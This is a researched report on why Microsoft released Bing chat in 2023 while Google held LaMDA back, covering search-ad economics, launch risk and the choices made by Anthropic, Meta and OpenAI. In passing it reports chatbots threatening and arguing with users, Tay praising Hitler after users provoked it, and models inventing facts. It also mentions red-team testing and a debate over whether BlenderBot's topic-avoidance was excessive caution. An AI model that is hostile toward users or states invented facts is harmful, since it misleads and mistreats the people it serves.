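# Launch risk in the 2023 chatbot race: why Microsoft released Bing chat while Google waited

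## The search market in late 2022 and what a chatbot put at risk

In February 2023 Microsoft and Google, the owners of the two largest search engines in the United States, each announced a chatbot to work alongside its search engine. Microsoft opened its chatbot, part of a new version of Bing, to a limited number of people on 7 February, and within days it was threatening and arguing with some users. Google had shown a comparable system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not released it to the general public. It announced Bard, which was built on LaMDA, one day before Microsoft's launch and opened it to the public six weeks later. The obvious explanation for Google's wait is that it had far more to lose in search, though how much more depends on how a search engine earns its money.

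### How search earns money

A search engine gives its results away and sells space among them. When someone types "car insurance", insurers compete in an automatic auction that takes a fraction of a second, and the winners' ads appear with the ordinary links. The advertiser usually pays only if someone clicks. Revenue from search ads is therefore roughly a product of three quantities:

queries × ad clicks per query × average price per click

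Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes yearly changes in the number of paid clicks (the first two quantities multiplied together) and in the price per click. In 2022 paid clicks rose 10% and the price per click fell 1%, implying revenue growth of about 9%. Revenue from "Google Search & other" did grow about 9%, from $149.0 billion to $162.5 billion.

About four in five Google searches have no commercial purpose that an advertiser would pay for, so ads on the remaining fifth cover the cost of answering all of them. Google also pays browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, because many people never change the default. Those payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. Bing is the default in Edge, the browser that comes with Windows, which is why it does better on desktop computers than on phones.

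When a chatbot gives a complete answer, the user has less reason to click on anything, including ads. Mathews (2023) reported in *The new Bing is out* that Microsoft was carrying its existing search ads over into the chat for the time being. Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing at Microsoft, expected chat to end up with fewer ads of higher value, but did not yet know what they would look like.

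The other disturbance is the cost to serve, meaning the computing cost of answering one query. On Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), a briefing for investors on launch day, the Morgan Stanley analyst Keith Weiss cited a cost of a couple of cents per chatbot query, which he attributed to OpenAI, and a worldwide total of 10 billion searches a day. At two cents each, answering all of those searches by chatbot would cost $200 million a day, or $73 billion a year, a little under half of Google's search revenue. Nobody planned to do that, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the cost to fall with scale, but the size of the sum helps explain why analysts asked both companies about it.

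### Who held the market

Search market shares vary considerably by country and device. Most published figures come from StatCounter, a web analytics firm that tracks which search engines send visitors to sites carrying its code. Google had 86.75% of the US market across all devices in October 2022, according to the StatCounter data in TechSpot's *Bing loses search market share to Google despite ChatGPT integration* (2023). Bing's share by the same measure was typically a little over 7% during 2022 and reached 7.82% in November, according to Search Engine Land's *The new Bing has failed to take any market share from Google* (2023). On US desktop computers alone, Mathews gave Google 84% and Bing less than 10% in February 2023.

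Worldwide the gap was wider. Kinsta, a web-hosting company, quoted StatCounter shares for June 2022 of 91.88% for Google and 3.19% for Bing on all devices. Bing looked strongest on desktop computers, where its worldwide share peaked at 9.92% in October 2022, according to Search Engine Land's *These 2 charts show Microsoft Bing’s search market share problem*. That was almost three times its worldwide share on all devices that month, which was 3.59%.

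The imbalance is starker in revenue. Google's $162.5 billion from "Search & other" made up 57% of Alphabet's $282.8 billion revenue in 2022. That line also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store, so search alone earned somewhat less. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2023), its annual report to US regulators, lists $11.6 billion from "search and news advertising" in the fiscal year to June 2022 and $12.2 billion in the year after, about 6% of the company's revenue in both years. The accounting years differ and both companies' figures include more than search, but Google's business was some thirteen or fourteen times the size of Microsoft's.

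### What a chatbot is, and why it is hard to test

The chatbots in this report run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies, so that it tends to answer questions usefully. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. No step checks whether a sentence is true. The model can produce a made-up court case because it resembles the real ones in the training text closely enough to be a likely continuation, and the wording is as assured as that of a correct answer. Supplying the model with search results, as Bing did, may give it the right answer, but it can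 still misread the results or add claims they don't contain.

Long conversations bring a different problem, because each reply depends on everything said so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. If a user coaxes one sulky answer out of it, that answer becomes part of the text the model is continuing and makes another more likely. Testers cannot try every conversation in advance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible sequences of just two tokens, and a long conversation runs to thousands. The software also picks tokens partly at random, so a conversation that went well once can go badly the next time, even if the user types the same words. And a million users will try things the testers didn't think of, sometimes with the aim of provoking the chatbot.

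A company learns how its chatbot behaves in long conversations largely by letting people have them. This is an argument for a staged release, in which the company opens the product to a limited group and widens access as it fixes problems. But it also means the first users encounter problems before the company knows about them.

### Incumbent, challenger, entrant

An incumbent is the company that holds most of a market, as Google did in web search. A challenger has a small share of a market that another company leads, as Microsoft did in search. Hood called Microsoft "a very small share player" on the launch-day call, and her colleague Phil Ockenden said each additional point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. An entrant launches without an existing business in the market, as OpenAI, the research company behind ChatGPT, did in November 2022.

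Microsoft and OpenAI were partners, and a success for either could hurt Google. Microsoft had been an investor in OpenAI since 2019, and DW's *Microsoft hopes AI can save Bing from Google search hegemony* (2023) mentioned a further investment in January 2023, reportedly of as much as $10 billion. The new Bing ran on an OpenAI model.

Each label applies to only one market, and Microsoft, the challenger in search, was a very large company. At the end of 2022, outside investors' shares in Microsoft were worth $1.8 trillion, which made it one of the most valuable companies in the world. More than 1.4 billion devices ran Windows every month. In cloud computing, which means renting out computing power and software over the internet, Google was the challenger. Google Cloud took in $26.3 billion in 2022 and was still losing money, while Microsoft reported $91.4 billion of cloud revenue in its 2022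 fiscal year (on a broader definition that includes Office subscriptions).

How much Microsoft had to lose depended on its reputation as well as Bing's market share. The company could have lost its entire search and news advertising business and kept 94% of its revenue, so it could afford a failed experiment with Bing. But it also sold software to businesses and governments that care whether a supplier is dependable, and a scandal in a small division can damage the whole company's reputation.

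### Three kinds of launch risk

Launch risk is the chance that releasing a product now instead of later will cause problems, and how serious those problems would be. A company's safety tolerance is the amount of known or suspected risk it accepts when it decides to release. A search chatbot in early 2023 carried at least three kinds of launch risk.

A chatbot can embarrass its maker in the press, for example by turning abusive during a long conversation with a reporter who then publishes the transcript. This is visible behavioral risk, the risk that the product says false, hostile or strange things in public and that people attribute them to its maker. It matters most for a company whose customers rely on what it tells them, and investors knew this. On Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023), held on 2 February, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how Google could bring its AI products to market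 without sacrificing quality or trust.

A chatbot can reduce ad revenue even when it works perfectly. Suppose a parent asks one to compare top-rated car seats (an example from Microsoft's presentation), reads a good summary and never clicks on an ad. If that parent would otherwise have searched on Google, Google loses the click, whichever company's chatbot wrote the summary. Microsoft could lose clicks on Bing in the same way, but far fewer than Google.

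Third-party harm falls on users or on society, and the company may never pay for it. For example, a chatbot might give a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller for a small child, and the parent might believe it, but the company may not learn that it happened.

A company has commercial reasons to worry about embarrassment and lost revenue. It has much weaker commercial reasons to worry about harm to third parties, unless lawsuits or press coverage make that harm costly to the company. So delaying a chatbot's release does not by itself show that a company cares about safety. The company could delay just to protect its ad revenue, and this would still spare the public the same mistakes.

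### What the evidence can show

Motives have to come from what people at these companies wrote and said, and most of them had an audience in mind.

Earnings calls and investor briefings are good evidence for dates, figures and public commitments, because misleading investors about facts is a legal risk. That risk is a weaker safeguard for predictions, since both the Alphabet and Microsoft calls opened with a warning that results could differ materially from what executives were about to say. The calls are even weaker evidence of what executives feared. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, how the company would balance the AI opportunity against the danger of disrupting the way its existing products make money. Pichai spoke of new kinds of searches that language models could serve and did not mention advertising. His answer shows what he wanted investors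 to hear, but people at Google may still have been worried. In its annual report for 2022, Alphabet did concede, in a single sentence, that new AI products "could affect our monetization trends".

Leaks are often more candid, but they are selective. A genuine internal email can still mislead, because the person who gave it to a newspaper chose that email and left out the others. A leak can show that a particular person held a view on a particular date, but it is much weaker evidence that the view was common or that any decision was based on it.

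Much of what executives have said under oath about search and AI comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google, which went to trial in September 2023. Google, accused of maintaining a monopoly, had a reason to describe chatbots as serious competition. Microsoft, whose chief executive Satya Nadella testified, had a reason to describe Google as nearly impossible to dislodge. The government also chose its exhibits to support its case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *StatCounter US General Search Engine Shares, Sept. 2022-Sept. 2023* (2023) marks the arrival of ChatGPT, the new Bing and Bard on a chart of market shares, so that the court could look for any effect on Google's lead. These interests don't make the testimony or the chart wrong, but testimony is most trustworthy when it goes against the witness's interest or when a document from the time supports it.

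### Timeline, May 2021 to May 2023

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2021 | Google | Unveils LaMDA, a language model for conversation |
| 11 May 2022 | Google | Announces LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen, an app for limited public trials |
| 11 June 2022 | Google | *The Washington Post* reports an engineer's claim that LaMDA is sentient |
| 5 August 2022 | Meta | Releases the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in the United States |
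| 25 August 2022 | Google | Opens registration for AI Test Kitchen |
| 15 November 2022 | Meta | Releases Galactica, a language model for science |
| 17 November 2022 | Meta | Withdraws the public demo of Galactica |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft | Announces a further investment in OpenAI |
| 2 February 2023 | Google | Tells investors it will make LaMDA available in the coming weeks and months |
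| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | Launches the new Bing, with chat, for a limited group |
| 16 February 2023 | Microsoft | *The New York Times* publishes a columnist's long conversation with Bing chat |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft | Limits the length of Bing conversations |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-4 |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Releases Claude |
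| 21 March 2023 | Google | Opens Bard to a waitlist in the United States and the United Kingdom |
| 4 May 2023 | Microsoft | Drops the waitlist for Bing chat |
| 10 May 2023 | Google | Announces Search Generative Experience, an experiment with AI answers in search |
| 25 May 2023 | Google | Admits the first users to Search Generative Experience |

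## Google keeps LaMDA from the public, 2020 to 2022

Google described its first large chatbot, Meena, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), published in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Paid testers then chatted with it about anything they liked, for at least 14 turns, and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was necessary because a program that answered "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to everything else made sense 70% of the time. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86% and the best of the older chatbots scored 56%. The researchers never encouraged testers to provoke Meena, so these scores don't show how it behaved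 with someone who wanted it to be offensive.

Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced Meena in the blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. They wrote that Google was not releasing a demo for the time being because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, but that it might give researchers the trained model a few months later.

### The refusals

The fullest account of what happened inside Google is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023 that Fox Business republished. Most of its sources are anonymous, but it names Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. He said the team had wanted to release Meena, even if only in a limited form, and that Google's leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.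 Pichai had announced these principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. They commit Google to testing its AI for safety and avoiding unfair bias, but they set no score that a chatbot has to reach, so the executives applying them had a lot of discretion.

Daniel De Freitas, the engineer who had started Meena as a side project, kept working on it, and Noam Shazeer joined him. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its rivals. With more data and computing power, the project became LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). The two men asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant (which more than 500 million people used every month) and later to release a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives repeatedly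 turned down the men's requests, at least once on the ground that the chatbot fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. It is unclear exactly who refused. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and had not been released more widely for various reasons over the years.

When De Freitas and Shazeer took steps to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist. Shazeer later explained that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He returned to Google and co-led its Gemini models, but by July 2026 he had left again, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

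The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post report from January 2023, lists Cohere, Adept, Inflection AI and Inworld AI among the language model companies that other former Google researchers had recently started. Holding LaMDA back also left Google with very little user feedback to learn from, because the model had almost no outside users. Shazeer said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used feedback from Character.AI's users to improve its chatbots.

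### What LaMDA could and couldn't do

Pichai unveiled LaMDA at Google's annual developer conference on 18 May 2021, with two prerecorded conversations in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Researchers had put the examples together only days earlier. The Next Web (2021) reported that the airplane called its conversation partner "my good friend" and Pluto complained of being underappreciated. Google's *LaMDA*, the accompanying announcement by two vice presidents, listed bias, hateful speech and misleading information among the dangers and called minimizing such risks "our highest priority".

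The research paper came out in January 2022. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described a model about 50 times the size of Meena, which works in several steps. It first generates a number of candidate replies. The same model then estimates how likely a human rater would be to call each candidate unsafe, and the system throws out those that fail a threshold. It ranks the rest by

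3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would give the reply that label. Making sense counts three times as much as the other two qualities because the researchers found that this weighting worked well.

The researchers also trained LaMDA to check facts by sending queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to revise its draft using the results. In one conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft included a claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That was hardly possible, since Miró's career was over by about the time of Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the 1970s. Two searches found nothing to support the claim, and the final reply instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arranging, with a link to a source.

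To measure how well this worked, the researchers defined groundedness as

replies whose factual claims a known source supports ÷ all replies that make factual claims

The full version of LaMDA could look things up, but only 73.2% of its replies about the outside world had a source behind them. This score doesn't directly measure accuracy, because a source can be wrong and a claim without one may still be true. LaMDA gave a citation in only 65% of the cases that called for one. When the researchers had it play Mount Everest for educational purposes, about 30% of its replies contained facts they couldn't trace to a known source.

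To improve safety, Google paid people to hold 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some of them deliberately hostile, and had others rate the replies. A reply counted as safe if, for each safety objective, at least two of three raters found no violation. Training on this data helped considerably, but LaMDA remained well behind human performance on both safety and groundedness. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a blog post about the paper, called the safety metric "very early work".

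Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of the testers who tried to provoke harmful responses from LaMDA found common problems rather than rare ones, and that the test conversations lasted only 5 to 10 turns. They also warned that people tend to attribute a personality to a system that talks like a person, even when they know it is a machine.

### The disputes over Gebru and Lemoine

While the LaMDA team was asking for a release, Google had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. In late 2020 she said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021 the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai demonstrated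 LaMDA on stage.

Gebru told the Post that ethicists like her had little power at Google ("If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting"). She thought the company was slow to release its AI because it had no business reason strong enough to risk its reputation. She had a grievance against Google, but people who knew the company from the inside told the Journal something similar. They said years of controversy had left executives wary of what a public demo could do to Google's reputation and its search advertising. The dispute may well have made Google more cautious, but out of fear of another scandal rather than because anyone had accepted her argument.

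In June 2022, *The Washington Post* reported that Google had suspended Blake Lemoine, an engineer, after he raised concerns that LaMDA was sentient. Google said it had investigated and found no merit in his claim, and AI researchers outside the company agreed that he was wrong (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). The company fired him in July for breaking its employment and data-security policies. Lemoine later said he was less interested in convincing the public that LaMDA was sentient than in warning that it was prejudiced against some races and religions (Fortune, 2022).

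Lemoine has also said several times that Google was close to a release. He told the Journal that the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but decided against it when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. He told the Post that Google had planned a full public release for the end of 2022. He told Futurism that Google was about to release something that fall but dropped it, partly because of safety concerns he had raised. These could be three different plans or one plan that kept slipping. Lemoine was a dismissed employee, and in two of the three accounts he is at least part of the reason the release didn't happen, so his claims call for some suspicion. But Mustafa Suleyman, a former Google executive who went on to run Microsoft AI, has also claimed that Google nearly launched a chatbot before OpenAI did, according to ITPro, so some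 kind of plan probably existed.

### AI Test Kitchen

Google let some people try LaMDA in 2022. In May, Ghahramani announced in *Understanding the world through language* (2022) that Google would gradually open an improved version, LaMDA 2, to small groups through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Android users in the United States were the first group and could join a waitlist from late August, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen to give users a taste* (2022).

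The app had three demos. Users could name a place and explore it in imagination, give LaMDA a goal and get back a list of smaller tasks, or talk to it about dogs. If they changed the subject in the third demo, LaMDA was supposed to bring the conversation back to dogs.

Google (2022) explained the precautions when it brought the app to New Zealand in October. Its red team, product experts who attack a system to expose its faults, had found that LaMDA had trouble telling harmless questions from hostile ones when they contained certain terms, and sometimes did not answer. It also produced stereotypes about people's gender or cultural background. Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content and for personal information, but admitted that the filters had not eliminated the risk. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

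Google released LaMDA in stages, but users who were allowed to talk to it only about dogs would not discover how it behaved in a long argument about politics.

A few professional writers also tried a writing assistant based on LaMDA. One of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, told O'Brien that it was impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways", though he believed Google was being thoughtful (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). The same article includes a November 2022 interview with Zoubin Ghahramani, the vice president of research who had announced AI Test Kitchen. When asked, in effect, whether Google would let people produce text and images in bulk without controls, he answered "no, not at this stage", because it would not be responsible for Google to be the one driving that. He said this four weeks before ChatGPT came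 out, so it was not an excuse for having fallen behind.

### The all-hands meeting of December 2022

About a week after ChatGPT's release, an employee at a Google all-hands meeting asked the company's leaders whether keeping such technology from the public had been a "missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had LaMDA for a while."

Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied. Dean said that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur reported. He agreed that ChatGPT met a real need, but said that such systems "can make stuff up" when they aren't sure of something, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, he was particularly concerned about bias, toxicity and safety in AI for search, and he and Pichai warned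 that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products. Dean also said that the company, which until then had mostly used language models behind the scenes, was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

Pichai was less specific. He called chatbots an area where Google had to balance being "bold and responsible", and he expected 2023 to be a turning point for the use of AI in conversation and search, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022).

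All of these quotations come from one CNBC report, which the other articles repeat. TechRadar pointed out in *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* that CNBC did not disclose how it knew what was said. Still, the remarks fit what Google was saying publicly. James Manyika, its senior vice president of technology and society, spoke that month of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). A few months later, a Google spokesman told the Journal that the company had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups about releasing AI. Dean's answer is more credible than most because he was speaking to colleagues, not investors. But he was defending a decision to employees who were unhappy with it, and he could expect a meeting of that size to leak.

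### Accuracy or reputation

Dean gave two reasons for Google's caution. Chatbots make things up, which is mainly a third-party harm, and releasing one could damage Google's reputation, which is a visible behavioral risk. A company could hold back a chatbot for either reason without caring about the other.

Google's concern for accuracy seems genuine. Its researchers put a lot of resources into reducing invented facts well before ChatGPT, and they published a failure rate of more than a quarter without pressure from a rival. The problem persisted, and people who had used tools based on LaMDA told the Journal that it sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

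Concern about accuracy can't explain all of Google's refusals, particularly its refusal to give outside researchers access. Researchers would have known that the chatbot's answers might be false, so it could have misled very few of them, and they might have found some of the rare failures that Google's own testers missed. But they might also have published those failures. A racist reply from Google's chatbot would have made the news, and the refusal makes more sense as a precaution against that. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Nemade also attributed the decision to public relations concerns and to the memory of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. "Google thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation", he said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting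 a Superior Chatbot*. Nemade left the project in 2020 and can't speak directly about the next two years, but in January 2023 the Post heard similar complaints from inside Google about fear of bad publicity.

Google's motive in the Lemoine affair is harder to judge. Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient did not make it any less accurate, so if Google did cancel a release over the controversy, embarrassment is the simplest explanation. But the LaMDA paper had warned that people would attribute a personality to the chatbot, and one of Google's own engineers had now done so. An executive who cared only about users could have taken that as a reason to wait.

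Dean's comparison with a startup is ambiguous too, because Google's greater caution could be meant to protect the company or the public. LaMDA would invent facts equally often whoever released it, but a false answer could do more harm to the public coming from Google than from OpenAI. Many more people would see it, and those who have relied on Google for years are more likely to believe it.

Most of Google's actions don't show whether it was protecting users or its brand, because long internal testing, a waitlist, filters and a chatbot limited to talking about dogs would protect both. These measures would also suit a company that wanted to protect its advertising, a concern that employees mentioned to the Post. That motive doesn't explain the first refusal well, because a demo of Meena making jokes was unlikely to reduce searches for things like car insurance. It better explains Google's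 reluctance to put a chatbot into search.

The timing of Google's change of course suggests that it had not been waiting for its chatbot to reach a fixed standard of accuracy. The company declared a "code red" to speed up its own AI products soon after ChatGPT appeared, and LaMDA cannot have become much more accurate in those few weeks. But ChatGPT had changed what Google stood to lose by waiting, and it showed that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up. It was less certain how far they would forgive Google for the same mistakes. One Google employee told the Post that people saw OpenAI as having "fewer sins to pay for" and that it could get away with such mistakes for now.

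## Three companies outside search: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in 2022

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all had working language models in 2022 and no search ads to lose. If Google held LaMDA back to protect its search business, these companies should have been quicker to release their models, but they made very different decisions. Anthropic kept its chatbot private. Meta released a chatbot and a science model, then withdrew the science model's public demo on its third day. OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry.

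### Anthropic keeps Claude private

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned with six senior colleagues in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with them in early 2021. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview from early 2025, he said they had not felt that OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building AI the right way. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a chatbot called Claude. Amodei thought it was far more powerful than anything he had seen before, but he decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME.

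Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research. It explained this choice in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay that came out six days before Claude. The company said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities.

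In later accounts, Amodei's main worry is that a public Claude would have pushed other companies into releasing chatbots before they were safe. This third-party harm is indirect, since it would come from products that Anthropic did not make. Better testing could not have removed this risk, because a perfectly behaved Claude would have alarmed competitors at least as much as a flawed one. The risk also stopped being a reason to wait as soon as another company went first, even if Claude had not improved. Amodei gave a similar account of the eventual release on a February 2026 podcast (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026), saying that Anthropic waited until someone else released a chatbot, then decided that the arms race had started and it could release its own.

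He also gave a more ordinary reason at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that Anthropic delayed Claude by roughly six months partly because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of its safety properties. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an automated summary of an interview with Tom Brown, adds that Anthropic did not yet have the infrastructure to serve Claude to the public. Automated summaries can distort what people say, but such a gap would be unsurprising in a company of 50 people. If the summary is right, Anthropic could not have matched ChatGPT's success just by opening Claude to everyone that summer.

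Perrigo estimated that the decision to delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", and in 2026 he said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Amodei has brought up the delay when interviewers questioned whether to believe companies that claim to be doing good, so he has an interest in making the loss sound large. The loss was also much harder to foresee in the summer of 2022, when no chatbot had gained a million users in five days. ChatGPT later did, which its developers had not expected.

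Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic had spent the previous few months testing Claude with business partners, including Notion, Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo, according to its *Introducing Claude* (2023). This was a staged release, though by then ChatGPT had removed Anthropic's main reason for waiting.

### Meta's two releases

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was an incumbent in social media but an entrant in chatbots. It released BlenderBot 3 in the United States on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the chatbot made racist comments that month and that Meta defended it and left it online.

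The public was not very interested in BlenderBot. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that "the reason it was boring was because it was made safe" and complained that Meta had been "overly careful about content moderation". For example, BlenderBot would change the subject if someone asked about religion, whereas ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress or compare God to a flyswatter.

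But a chatbot that makes racist comments is not safe. Avoiding whole topics frustrates people with innocent questions and doesn't prevent offensive remarks about other topics. Meta's caution seems to have lost it users without giving it much protection. LeCun was also speaking in January 2023, when he had to explain why so few people had noticed Meta's chatbot, and excessive care is a flattering explanation. Mark Riedl, a machine learning expert at Georgia Tech, gave another explanation in the *Washington Post* article that the Inquirer had republished. He said OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Meta's or Google's, but that OpenAI had spent two years collecting feedback from people who used its models.

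Meta's second release went worse. On 15 November it unveiled Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles to help researchers find and write up knowledge. LeCun announced on Twitter that people could type in some text and get a paper with references and formulas. Users who tested it found that it could also write realistic nonsense, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). A language model can imitate the style and layout of scientific papers much more easily than it can get the facts right, and a formula next to a false claim makes the claim look more believable.

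Reporters disagreed about how offensive Galactica was. Ars Technica's headline called its writing racist, but Voicebot's *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) said it had avoided the usual racism and bigotry. Both outlets agreed that the criticism was about accuracy at least as much as offensiveness.

On 17 November the Galactica team thanked people for their feedback and paused the demo. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" LeCun tweeted, according to an MIT Technology Review article that the blogger Hasnain quoted. The article blamed Meta's "hubris" and said that big technology companies had a blind spot about the limitations of language models. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* reproduced that passage.

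Meta probably treated the two products differently because it had promised different things for each. People expect an experimental chatbot to say odd things, but a science tool that makes up science can't serve its purpose. Galactica's intended users were also the people best able to spot its mistakes. The pause reduced both Meta's embarrassment and the number of fake papers people could generate, so it doesn't show which Meta cared about more. LeCun, at least, doesn't seem to have thought the harm was serious. Meta also kept offering the models to researchers, which Google had refused to do with LaMDA.

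Meta had procedures meant to prevent this sort of embarrassment. Someone familiar with its internal discussions told the Post that before publishing research, employees had to answer questions about how people might misinterpret it, and that public relations staff reviewed some projects. By January 2023, after ChatGPT's success, some employees were writing internal memos urging Meta to approve AI projects faster.

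### OpenAI decides to release ChatGPT

OpenAI started building what became ChatGPT in early 2022 to improve its language models. Its existing model, GPT-3, often failed to produce what users wanted. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) explained that a chatbot looked like a good way to train a better model, because people's responses in conversation would show where it had done well and where it needed to improve.

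The chatbot's first testers were unenthusiastic and didn't know what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build chatbots for experts in particular fields, but it lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the company finally released the general chatbot almost as a last resort, and that he had doubted it would work. "None of us were that enamored by it," he told Forbes, in an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

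A June 2026 Reuters article, republished by Inside Retail, gives competition a larger role. According to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, its chief executive, heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

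These accounts are compatible. OpenAI's low expectations explain why releasing ChatGPT seemed to carry little risk, and the rumors explain why OpenAI released it in November. But Reuters' sources were anonymous and described events from more than three years earlier. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so people close to either might have wanted to influence the story.

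Money may also have been a factor in ChatGPT's release. OpenAI was raising a large amount at the time, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. It had good reason to show investors something new, because it was losing 18 times its revenue. Documents Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, not counting employee stock options.

If Reuters is right, Claude helped start the race that Amodei wanted to avoid, even though the public could not use it. ChatGPT came out about three months after he decided to wait, so the race still started about three months later than it would have if Anthropic had released Claude immediately. But if the rumors had never reached Altman, OpenAI might have waited until March, which would have delayed the race by more than three additional months.

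Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Perrigo. In this game theory problem, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Here, betraying meant releasing early. Anthropic cooperated by holding Claude back, but Amodei had not promised Altman that it would keep doing so, and Altman could reasonably fear that Claude would come out the following week.

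### The research preview and what came before it

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview". On launch day, 30 November 2022, Altman described it as an early demo that still had a lot of limitations and was "very much a research release". That was a fair description of a project that had begun as research, and it gave users less reason to be angry about mistakes. But OpenAI did not stage the release. Anyone could sign up for free and talk to the chatbot about almost anything, unlike in Google's AI Test Kitchen.

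OpenAI had tested ChatGPT before releasing it, but Brockman described only whether people found it useful in those tests, not how it behaved when someone tried to provoke it. The company had also hired a contractor whose workers in Kenya identified toxic, sexual and violent passages, which OpenAI used to reduce such content. Some of these workers later reported mental health problems from the work, Kahn wrote, citing an investigation by Time.

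Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, argued that releasing products is the only way to find out how people will use and misuse them. With GPT-3, OpenAI's biggest fear had been political disinformation, but the most common malicious use was advertising spam. The company also hadn't expected people to use GPT-3 to write computer code. Murati also thought that society would adapt better to powerful AI if people saw weaker versions first.

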